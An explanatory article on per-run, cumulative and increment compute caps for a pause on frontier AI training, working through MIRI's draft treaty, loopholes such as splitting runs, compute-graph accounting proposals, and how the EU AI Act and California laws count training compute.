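# Per-run and cumulative compute caps in a pause on frontier AI training

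## What a compute cap counts

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Proposals for a pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often take this form. Developers could keep using their existing models and train small new ones, but nobody could use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations to train a model. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an early treaty of this kind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and data centres that would stop any training run above a critical threshold.

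The effect of a compute cap depends on which training it counts as well as on the number it sets. Developers usually train a model in several stages, saving it and training it again later, and many start from a model that another company has released. A cap can apply to each stage separately or to all of them together. Under the same numerical limit, a stage of training can be allowed if it is counted separately but prohibited if earlier stages are included.

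### Training in stages

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses the parameters to turn an input into an output. During training, software compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this over trillions of tokens.

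The developer can save the current values of the parameters at any moment as a checkpoint and resume training from it later. Large runs depend on checkpoints because hardware fails so often. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that a chip failed about every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3. Restarting from a checkpoint after a fault is the same kind of operation as restarting a year later with new data. A stop in training therefore does not by itself end a training run, and whoever writes a cap has to define when a run ends.

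Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, gives the model its general knowledge from a broad collection of data. Post-training follows, using methods such as fine-tuning, which trains the model on smaller, chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn through reinforcement learning. Much of the argument over caps concerns continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished model on broad data again, at something like the original scale.

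The share of computation used by each stage of training has been changing. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the total, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research institute Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, took about 1 per cent as much computation as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that post-training took roughly 20 per cent of the total computation.

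*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes in its review of treaty proposals that there is no agreement on whether a threshold should include post-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. One of their reasons is that many developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring every version would be a heavy burden. Another is that fine-tuning took too little compute to matter, but that reason has weakened since they wrote.

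### Six operations per parameter per token

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's FLOP per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰. Numbers of this size are usually written in shorthand, with 1e24 meaning 10²⁴, or a one followed by 24 zeros. A single A100 would need about a century to perform that many operations.

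For language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many operations, or four. If the developer runs the same data through the model twice, the tokens count twice.

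Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count toward N. Such a model can be very large on disk and still take little compute to train by this measure.

How good is the estimate? Erben and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06e25. The difference is about 6 per cent, which is small beside the gaps between the rules under discussion here. (A second method works from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.)

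The formula is much less accurate when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. By the same study's figures, it used about 5.4e13 FLOP to choose each move and about 1e11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because the moves were tailored to the model at that point in its training and would be much less useful for training any other. Reinforcement learning on language models is similar, because the model writes answers and then learns from their scores, so 6 × N × D is better treated as a minimum for that stage.

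### Why the limit falls on computation

Advocates of a pause worry about capability, and a rule could in principle limit capability directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* why it chose to limit training compute instead. Nobody knows what a model can do until after training, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. But the developer chooses the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) before training starts, so a regulator can know the approximate total FLOP in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that companies calculate this total anyway, because a large run costs millions of dollars and they have to budget for it.

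The case for a compute cap also depends on computation roughly tracking capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used in pre-training and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler describe this as a chain from computation to loss to capability to risk, but each step is only loosely related to the next. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts, for instance, that OpenAI's early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2e22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. An observer could not have predicted from the loss that the jump would come at that point.

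Capability can also rise with very little extra computation. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent as much computation as its original training. Better algorithms and data have a similar effect across the field. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. It proposes restricting research on algorithms as well, which would keep the relationship between computation and capability steadier. Without such a restriction, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year.

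Heim and Koessler draw a more modest conclusion from the same evidence, that a threshold should mostly serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, with later decisions based on tests of the finished model. A pause relies more heavily on the threshold, because it makes all training above the cap illegal.

Some plans for slowing AI don't count training FLOP. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the merits of limits based on loss. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave less for building the next model.

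### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP,

or 9e23. Suppose too that the cap is 1e24. That figure comes from a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also has a separate and lower limit on post-training that this example leaves aside. The run is legal, with a tenth of the cap to spare.

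Some months later the developer loads the final checkpoint and trains it on 5 trillion more tokens. The second run uses another 9e23 FLOP, which brings the model's total training compute to 1.8e24 FLOP.

Whether the second run is legal depends on which of three rules applies. A per-run cap limits the computation in any single training run. A cumulative cap limits the total computation across a model's lineage, which is the model and all the earlier models that went into it. An increment cap limits the computation a developer may add to an existing model, either as a fixed amount or as a share of the model's earlier training.

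Suppose successive runs use amounts of compute c₁, c₂ and so on, and the cap is L. A per-run cap requires each c to be at most L, while a cumulative cap requires their sum to be at most L. An increment cap limits each new c to a fixed allowance or a fraction of the sum so far. It applies only to existing models, so new models need a separate limit.

The table shows how the rules apply to the example after the first run. Headroom is how much more training a rule allows on the model. The 10 per cent in the last row is only an illustration.

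| Rule | Second run of 9e23 FLOP | Headroom after the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap of 1e24 | Allowed | 1e24 FLOP in each new run (about 5.6 trillion tokens) |
| Cumulative cap of 1e24 | Forbidden | 1e23 FLOP in all (about 560 billion tokens) |
| Increment cap of 10 per cent of earlier training | Forbidden | 9e22 FLOP (500 billion tokens) |

If the developer had planned all 10 trillion tokens as one run, the per-run cap would also have forbidden it. The total is 1.8e24 FLOP either way.

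### Chains and branches

The lineage in this example is a chain in which each model has one parent, so the total is the sum of the runs. Even here, a regulator who took totals for a cumulative cap straight from public sources would be comparing figures that count different things. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run. Under the accounting rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a model's total includes the compute for any pre-trained base model used as a component, but fine-tuning goes in a separate column.

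Lineages also branch. If the developer releases the first checkpoint, one company might train it further on medical text and another on computer code. The two new models share a parent but have separate totals. The medical training does not count towards the coding model's total because it was not used to make that model.

Branches can also rejoin, because developers sometimes merge models, for instance by averaging their parameters. The merged model has two or more parents, so its lineage is a graph, and adding up its compute requires another rule. Suppose each of the two companies trained its branch on 200 billion tokens, which takes 3.6e22 FLOP, and someone merges the results. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once and then adding the training unique to each branch. That gives 9.72e23 FLOP, just under the cap. Adding the parents' full totals would count the original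 9e23 twice and give the same model a total of 1.87e24, nearly double the cap.

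## The case for capping each training run

To calculate a merged model's cumulative compute, a regulator needs records of every earlier model and a rule for counting ancestors that two parents share. A per-run cap avoids this because it applies only to the run that a developer is about to start. Supporters accept less control over what repeated training can produce in exchange for a limit that inspectors can apply immediately.

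### An event that inspectors can attend

Inspectors can enforce a cap on each training run before the model is finished, rather than having to establish afterwards what went into it. A large run uses specific chips in specific data centres and starts on a specific day, and the developer can estimate its total FLOP beforehand. Inspectors can check the plan and refuse it if the total is too high. During the run, they can check whether the chips are doing what the developer declared, and stop the run if they are not.

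All of these checks concern the present, which is an advantage because a model's past is often obscure. Scher and colleagues charted the training compute of well-known models, but they had confident estimates for only some of them because public data was lacking. Suppose a hospital downloads a model without a confident estimate and wants to fine-tune it on its own records. Under a per-run cap, the hospital only has to count its own computation. Under a cumulative cap, it would also need a figure that the original developer may never have released, and if the developer had understated that figure, the hospital could break the rule without knowing. MIRI lists among the advantages of compute limits that they are hard to cross by accident, and this advantage is greatest when the limit covers only a developer's own run.

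A limit on training runs also lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, and the drafters see no feasible way to stop people from running them. They also treat continued use as a reason for countries to join, since members could keep their AI chips and run today's services on them under supervision.

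By contrast, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023, would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any AI system above a threshold that starts at 1e24 FLOP. If it had come into force in mid-2025, it would have made all of those 50 to 100 models illegal to run or even to keep.

Miotti and Wasil define their threshold by the compute required to develop a system. This is most naturally read as a cumulative total, since every run that went into a system helped to develop it. But their treaty has no rule for counting compute, and its article on emergencies refers to stopping "a training run" around the moment it crosses the threshold, which suggests that the threshold applies to each run separately.

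A cumulative cap could be narrower than that treaty, applying only to new training and leaving people free to run old models. It would still prevent any further training of a model already above the cap, whereas a per-run cap would let people keep adapting it.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest example of a per-run cap is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Pre-training is the run that first sets the parameters, using large datasets, before any adaptation to particular tasks or fields. Post-training is any later training run, and includes all training on a model that existed before the agreement took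 effect, however broad the data.

Article IV bans any training run above 1e24 FLOP and any post-training run above 1e23. Smaller runs still need permission if they exceed 1e22. The country where the run will take place must report it in advance to the agreement's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve it in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and order a halt if the model shows worrying capabilities. Runs below 1e22 need no approval or reporting.

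Article II also prevents one kind of undercounting by counting an operation on 8-bit numbers in full. Chips work faster when they store numbers in fewer bits, and a developer might otherwise argue that an 8-bit operation should count as only part of a 16-bit one.

A limit on runs would mean little if developers could train out of sight, so countries would also have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into monitored facilities. The drafters chose 16 partly because so few chips would take so long to reach the main limit. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them perform

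16 × 990 × 10¹² = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

and the time they need to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days.

This calculation assumes full utilisation, with the chips running continuously at their top 16-bit speed, which real training never achieves. Scher and colleagues get the same answer from more realistic assumptions, 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which offsets the halved utilisation. Training in 16-bit format at 50 per cent utilisation would take four years.

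MIRI thinks a 730-day training run would be unprecedentedly long and that other countries might detect it. The lower limits offer much less protection, because the same 16 chips would reach the post-training limit of 1e23 in 73 days and the reporting threshold of 1e22 in about a week.

### Nine runs in place of one

The developer in the earlier example used 9e23 FLOP to train a model on 5 trillion tokens. MIRI's draft would allow this run if the inspectors approve, because it is pre-training below the 1e24 limit. The second run, on 5 trillion more tokens, appears to count as post-training because it comes after pre-training. It would then be illegal, since it uses nine times the post-training limit.

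The developer might dispute that, because the second run sounds like pre-training. It uses broad data and comes before any adaptation to particular tasks. But if it continues the first run, the total is 1.8e24, and the developer has broken the higher limit instead. The run is legal only if it counts as a separate pre-training run, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of pre-training as the run that *initially* sets the parameters. The developer has a better argument from the drafters' notes, where the drafters explain that they meant the 1e23 limit for models older than the agreement. But the wording of Article II is broader and also covers new models.

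The draft blocks the two-stage plan, which a per-run cap of 1e24 FLOP alone would have allowed, but a developer could still divide the second stage into smaller runs. A run of exactly 1e23 FLOP is within the post-training limit, and nine of them use as much compute as the forbidden run.

| Second stage of 9e23 FLOP, carried out as | Tokens in each run | Position under Articles II and IV |
|---|---|---|
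| One run of 9e23 | 5 trillion | Illegal |
| Nine runs of 1e23 | About 556 billion | Legal if inspectors approve each one |
| About ninety runs, each just under 1e22 | About 56 billion | Legal without any report |

The developer could continue past nine runs, because each further run would face the same limit as the first. A tenth run would bring the added computation to 1e24, as much as the draft allows for training a new model from scratch, and the model's total to 1.9e24.

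None of the agreement's fifteen articles provides for adding up the compute used in successive runs on the same model. Two articles address related forms of evasion. Article V forbids countries to break up chip clusters to escape monitoring, but it concerns hardware. Article VIII restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but resuming training from a checkpoint is hardly such a method, since developers do it routinely.

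The gap may be an oversight. In their notes to Article II, Scher and colleagues describe the limits as applying to "the total operations used to train an AI", which describes a cumulative cap. The gap would also be fairly easy to fix, because the technical body can propose new definitions without a formal amendment, although the United States and China can each veto them.

### Can inspectors refuse a series?

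A defender of the draft can reply that it needs no counting rule, because every run above 1e22 requires approval. The ninth application would include code that loads the model from the eighth run, and inspectors from either country could reject it. MIRI's later *Summary* of the agreement keeps the requirement that both countries approve. Under Article XIII, the technical body can also test models trained within the limits. Nine short runs might be safer than one long one, because evaluators could examine the model eight times before it was finished.

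This is a good reply for runs of 1e23, but it weakens part of the original case. An inspector who refuses the ninth run because of the first eight is enforcing a cumulative cap without a stated limit. The inspector needs the model's history, which the per-run rule was supposed to make unnecessary, and the developer can't tell in advance when refusals will begin. Since the inspectors represent rival governments, each side could also suspect the other of refusing runs to hold back its industry. A published limit on the whole series of runs would avoid that dispute.

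How much protection approval gives also depends on what happens when the agency doesn't respond. In another version of the draft, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run counts as approved if the treaty's agency doesn't respond to a report within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, but an overworked office could let a series of runs through by missing deadlines. The November 2025 text is stricter, since nobody may start such a run without written approval.

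Approval does not help with runs below 1e22 FLOP. Ninety such runs would take most of two years on 16 H100s, so splitting saves the developer no time at that scale. On a large cluster they would take about a day, since 10,000 H100s reach 1e22 FLOP in about 17 minutes by Scher and colleagues' figures. A cluster of that size would be in a monitored facility, and the monitors might well notice the same model stopping and restarting ninety times. But Article IV expressly permits each of those runs without oversight, so the monitors would need a rule for treating them as one.

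*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the paper that proposes a "Compute Pause Button", faces the same problem in hardware. One of its tools is a chip that shuts down after a set number of operations. Al Ramiah and her co-authors acknowledge that a developer could evade this by splitting a large run into many small ones that each stay under the cap. To catch this, they call for coordinated checks across separate systems, possibly backed by limits on cluster size or central licence servers. Splitting also weakens another of their tools, a limit on how many chips can be networked together, and they would use it only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total compute use over time. In one design they quote for the capped chips, by Petrie and colleagues, each chip would issue a receipt for each piece of computation, so that an auditor could trace a model back to its random starting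 values and add up the compute used across its whole lineage. The proposal therefore starts with a limit on runs but ends up relying on the measurement that a cumulative cap requires.

### Interruptions and restarts

Developers could evade a per-run cap by splitting a large run into smaller ones, so the cap's drafters have to decide when several runs count as one. Interrupted runs are the easy case. Under MIRI's draft, each report includes an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors could treat the approved estimate as a budget. A developer whose run stopped because of a chip failure would then continue under the same approval, and the computation before and after the failure would count toward the same budget. However long the interruption lasted, it would still be the approved run, provided that the code and data were the same.

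If training goes wrong, the developer may restart from a checkpoint several days old and discard all the work since. A cap should probably count the discarded computation, even though it left nothing in the final parameters and a rule based purely on capability would exclude it. The chips did perform those operations, and an exemption would tempt developers to relabel useful work as waste.

A budget of this kind works for accidents because the developer wants to finish the approved run, but it doesn't stop a developer from deliberately splitting a run by ending it and applying for a new one. The test for whether two runs belong together must therefore be based on something other than the developer's description of them.

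### Group explosions in the 1976 treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for putting numerical caps in an agreement. The treaty limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons. In 1976 the two countries signed the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, which set the same limit for explosions outside the weapon test sites. It also had to deal with projects that set off several charges almost at once.

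To address this, the negotiators created a category called a "group explosion". Two or more explosions form a group if no more than five seconds pass between one and the next, and if straight lines of at most 40 kilometres each can connect all the sites. These limits apply to each link rather than to the whole group, so ten charges in a row, each 40 kilometres and five seconds from the next, make a single group even though the first and last are 360 kilometres and 45 seconds apart.

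Each explosion in a group still had to stay within 150 kilotons. The combined yield could exceed that limit only if the other country could identify and measure each explosion separately, and it could never exceed 1.5 megatons. *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that distant seismometers couldn't reliably tell the explosions in a group apart, so a country might have hidden an oversized one among the others. Under the terms it describes, observers could measure each explosion on site once the planned total passed 150 kilotons. Above 500 kilotons, they could also set up their own seismometers to look for undeclared charges.

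Two features of this arrangement would carry over to AI. It defines a group by measurable facts, so nobody has to prove that a country meant to evade the limit. It also makes inspection more intrusive as the total grows, a middle course between ignoring a series and banning it. Drafters could treat a series of post-training runs the same way, with closer scrutiny as the total rises towards a fixed ceiling. Applying the treaty's ten-to-one ratio to MIRI's post-training limit would give a ceiling of 1e24.

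Training runs build on one another in a way that nuclear explosions don't. Ten separate 150-kiloton explosions don't add up to a 1.5-megaton bomb. Once explosions were far enough apart for seismometers to distinguish them, the negotiators had no reason to add their yields together, and the treaty doesn't limit how many a country may carry out. Each training run, however, starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Leaving a gap between two runs makes them easier to measure separately but doesn't make the resulting model any weaker.

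### Time windows and common control

The simplest equivalent of the five-second rule is a time window. Suppose all training on one model within any 90 days counted as a single run. Under the 1e23 limit, the developer in the example could still do nine post-training runs, but the ninth could not begin until 720 days after the first. With a one-year window, the wait would be eight years. An auditor would need only the model's history within the window, which preserves much of the simplicity of a per-run cap.

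A cap that applies over a time window limits how fast a developer can add compute to a model, but not the total. That might be enough for a pause of a year or two. But Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could last for decades. Over twenty years, a one-year window would let a developer add 2e24 FLOP to a single model, twice what the draft allows for training a new one.

The window also needs a rule about which runs it covers. If it covers every run that starts from the same base model, a company that fine-tunes one base model separately for fifty customers would have all fifty runs added together, even though each customer's model includes only one of them. If it covers only successive runs on the same model, a developer could train ten copies in parallel on different data and merge them at the end without having their compute added together. The rule therefore has to count successive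 runs together and include parallel runs when their models are merged.

A company could get around a rule that adds up only its own runs by passing the checkpoint to a subsidiary or paying a contractor to train the next stage. Drafters can address this by treating companies that are under common control or working to a shared plan as one developer. Ownership and contracts leave records, so regulators could identify these companies.

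A common-control test doesn't help with models that anyone can download. One company might add 1e23 FLOP to an open model and release the result, and a year later a second company in another country might add 1e23 more, without any contact between them. After ten such companies, the model has gained 1e24 FLOP, but no test of timing, ownership or intent connects the runs, because their only link is that each started from the parameters the previous one released. A rule that counted the runs together would have to track those parameters from owner to owner for as long as anyone kept training them, which would make it a cumulative cap.

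## The case for capping the total compute of a lineage

A cumulative cap counts all the compute that went into the final model, including the compute a limit on the latest run would miss because it was spent on earlier runs whose parameters the latest one builds on.

### Equal models, equal treatment

Suppose the developer in the running example plans from the start to train on 10 trillion tokens. Halfway through, it saves the parameters and the other values that the training software carries from one step to the next, then shuts down the chips. The next morning it loads them and resumes training. The chips perform the same calculations as they would have without the break, so the finished model is the same apart from tiny rounding differences. But if the break counts as the end of a run, a per-run cap of 1e24 allows this training, though it would forbid it without the break.

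Few developers would divide their training so neatly, and a model may lose some capability when its developer resumes training a year later with new data. A small loss might justify discounting the earlier compute slightly, but a per-run cap ignores that compute entirely.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a company could get around a legal compute threshold by fine-tuning a model that falls below it instead of training a larger one from scratch. They want regulators to count extensive fine-tuning, partly out of fairness, so that models with the same capabilities face the same rules however they were made.

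A cumulative cap also limits the total compute used to train the finished model, however many companies train it and however long they wait between runs. Drafters therefore don't need time windows or ownership tests, although regulators do need to know the model's training history. A fixed total also makes the limit easier to choose, because regulators can base it on what models trained with that much compute can do. If they decide that models trained with 1e24 FLOP are acceptable, the evidence behind that decision is little help in judging a model that has been through ten training runs of that size.

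The same reasoning favours counting every stage of training. Heim and Koessler list the correlation between training compute and capability as one advantage of compute thresholds. Reinforcement learning now contributes a good deal of that capability. Kaplan points out that a model's pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would miss whatever the model learned in that stage. A limit on pre-training compute would miss it too.

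Even a total that includes every stage of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. New training can overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model trained for months on legal documents may lose some of the mathematics it once knew, but its total would still include the compute spent on mathematics. A cumulative cap is too strict in such cases, while a per-run cap is too lenient whenever the earlier learning survives. The second error is probably more common, because developers who continue training a model usually want to keep what it has learned.

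### The compute-graph proposal

In *Compute Thresholds* (2023), a LessWrong post, AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed an unusually thorough way to count cumulative compute. He wanted to reduce the risk of a "lab leak", an accident during the training of a powerful model. His rules apply to "compute graph size", which is all the computation in the causal history of a proposed run, going back to before September 2021.

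That history includes any base model the developer is fine-tuning and any models that generated some of the training data. The rule is recursive, so it applies to each of those models in turn. If a developer fine-tunes model Y, which is a fine-tuned version of model X, the compute for X and Y counts against the limit for the new run.

If the rule also counts the compute of models that generated the training data, it reaches well beyond a single chain of checkpoints. Suppose a developer uses 3e23 FLOP to train a new model from random starting values on text generated by the 9e23 FLOP model in the running example. The new model shares no parameters with the old one, but its compute graph contains at least 1.2e24 FLOP, plus the compute used to generate the text, so it would exceed a cap of 1e24 FLOP.

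Dalrymple provides a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a developer can stop tracing causes backwards. Every value that enters the computation must start either as a random number drawn from a normal distribution or as data that provably existed before September 2021. If a developer joins several pieces of old data together, the order must be random. Dalrymple doesn't explain these details, but the date is more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, after which AI-written text became common online. The random order presumably stops developers from using a powerful model to arrange the data in the most instructive sequence without counting that model's compute.

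The safe harbour has a gap because its wording restricts the order of the old data but not its selection. A developer could apparently have a powerful recent model pick the most useful documents from before September 2021, then train on them without counting that model's compute.

Dalrymple would measure the graph in "standard FLOP", which give less weight to operations on less precise numbers. His suggested weights are 0.7 for a multiplication in a 4-bit format, 1 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit, 1.3 for 32-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. If the same weights apply to additions, the first run in the running example comes to

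9 × 10²³ × 1.2 = 1.08 × 10²⁴ standard FLOP

in 16-bit format, and is over a cap of 1e24. In 8-bit format it stays at 9e23 and is legal. Dalrymple describes the weights as negotiable and suggests basing them on how well models trained in each format predict text. MIRI's draft agreement avoids the question by counting an 8-bit operation in full.

The proposal has two thresholds, and Dalrymple doesn't put a number on either. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, specialist inspectors from a government or an international body must oversee the run while it happens. They must have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed fraction of the run's compute budget, and can pause training if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. Below the Frontier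 threshold, evaluators can wait until training has finished, provided the model's outputs have not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

Training above the Horizon threshold, the higher of the two, is forbidden by default. An exception is possible only if a supermajority of an international expert board accepts the case for the run's safety mechanisms and every party to the rules agrees.

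Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capability. If researchers discovered a way to train models with less compute, the expert board could vote to lower the thresholds through a fast but formal procedure.

Dalrymple left licensing, chip tracking and verification of graph size for later work. Verification is a large omission because a developer would need records for a model's direct ancestors and for every model that contributed text to its training data.

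### A cap on recursive training compute

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, uses a similar measure. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines a model's "Training Compute" through a causal graph. The graph for a given output contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed the output. When in doubt, an auditor should assume that a computation belongs in the graph.

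Under a lineage cap, a fine-tuned model's total compute is its base model's total plus the compute used for fine-tuning and any used to prepare the fine-tuning data. A distilled model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so its total includes the compute used to train both models.

Unlike Dalrymple, Aguirre stops the trace wherever a human has significantly changed the input. Suppose an AI system drafts a textbook in 2025 and an editor rewrites it heavily. The system's training compute would not count toward the total for any model trained on the book under Aguirre's rule, but it would under Dalrymple's, because the book did not exist before September 2021. Aguirre's rule is more lenient and would probably suit ordinary publishing better, but an auditor would have to judge how much editing is significant, which is harder than checking a date.

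Aguirre proposes prohibiting Training Compute above 1e27 FLOP and separately limiting how fast a model may run. The US government would first ask companies to stop new runs that might exceed the training limit. It would then require them to register runs above 1e25 FLOP, and would later negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could show a very high level of safety.

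His accounting leaves out a large item, the compute spent on discarded models. If a developer trains several models and a person discards all but one, the discarded trials don't count toward the survivor's total, even though they help the developer learn what works. A company-wide limit would count this compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and limit the share that goes to capabilities research, which falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent in their example. Such a limit slows a company's research as a whole but doesn't set a maximum for any one model, so it would complement a cumulative cap rather than replace it.

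### Cumulative counting in law

Legislators have already written definitions that add up the compute used across a model's training, although they use them to decide which developers have extra duties rather than to cap compute. The table shows how four legal texts would apply to a model that one developer trains in two stages, each using 60 per cent of the threshold.

| Legal text | Threshold | Does the second stage take the model over? |
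|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 1e26 | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 1e26 | Apparently not |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 1e26 | Yes |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 1e25 | Yes |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions more fully and could have clarified this, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

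California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, mentioned fine-tuning but left the same gap. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting later training only if the original model had already passed 1e26 operations. A developer could have trained a model to just below that threshold, then used as much compute again on further training, without the result becoming a "covered model".

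California closed the gap in its next attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53. The act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. That total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

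This definition works well when one company does all the training, but it is less clear when several companies train a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 6e25 operations, then a second and a third each add 3e25, for a lineage total of 1.2e26. Because the statute refers to the original run and to modifications "the developer" applies, the third company could argue that its count leaves out the second company's training and is only 9e25. It could also point to the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on how much computing power that person "has used, or intends to use". A treaty that borrowed this wording for a cap would need to state that everyone's training counts.

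SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative" computation used for its training exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count toward the total.

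### Whether the EU count stops at deployment

Recital 111 describes these activities as intended to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment". A provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) might conclude that compute used after release doesn't count. It could release a model trained with 8e24 FLOP, train it with 8e24 more over the following year, and still report 8e24.

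The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, reads it differently. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, as part of the same model. Compute used after release appears to count toward the threshold, because even a provider that doesn't expect to reach it must monitor its compute throughout the lifecycle. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

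The wording of the Act also supports the Commission's reading. Article 51(2) contains no time limit, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Recital 111 says only that the total "includes" the listed activities. The extra training for an updated version also takes place before that version is deployed. The count therefore most likely continues after release, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

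This reading applies to the original provider. If another company modifies the model, the guidelines apply a separate test based on how much compute that company adds relative to the original training. The lifecycle rule prevents a provider from restarting its own count, but is narrower than a cap on a whole lineage.

The Commission's definition may also group too much together, because fifty specialised versions that a provider makes from one base model would count as one model with one lifecycle. The guidelines' annex points to a more sensible result. Under it, providers count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which for any one version would leave out the training of the others.

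### Duties instead of prohibitions

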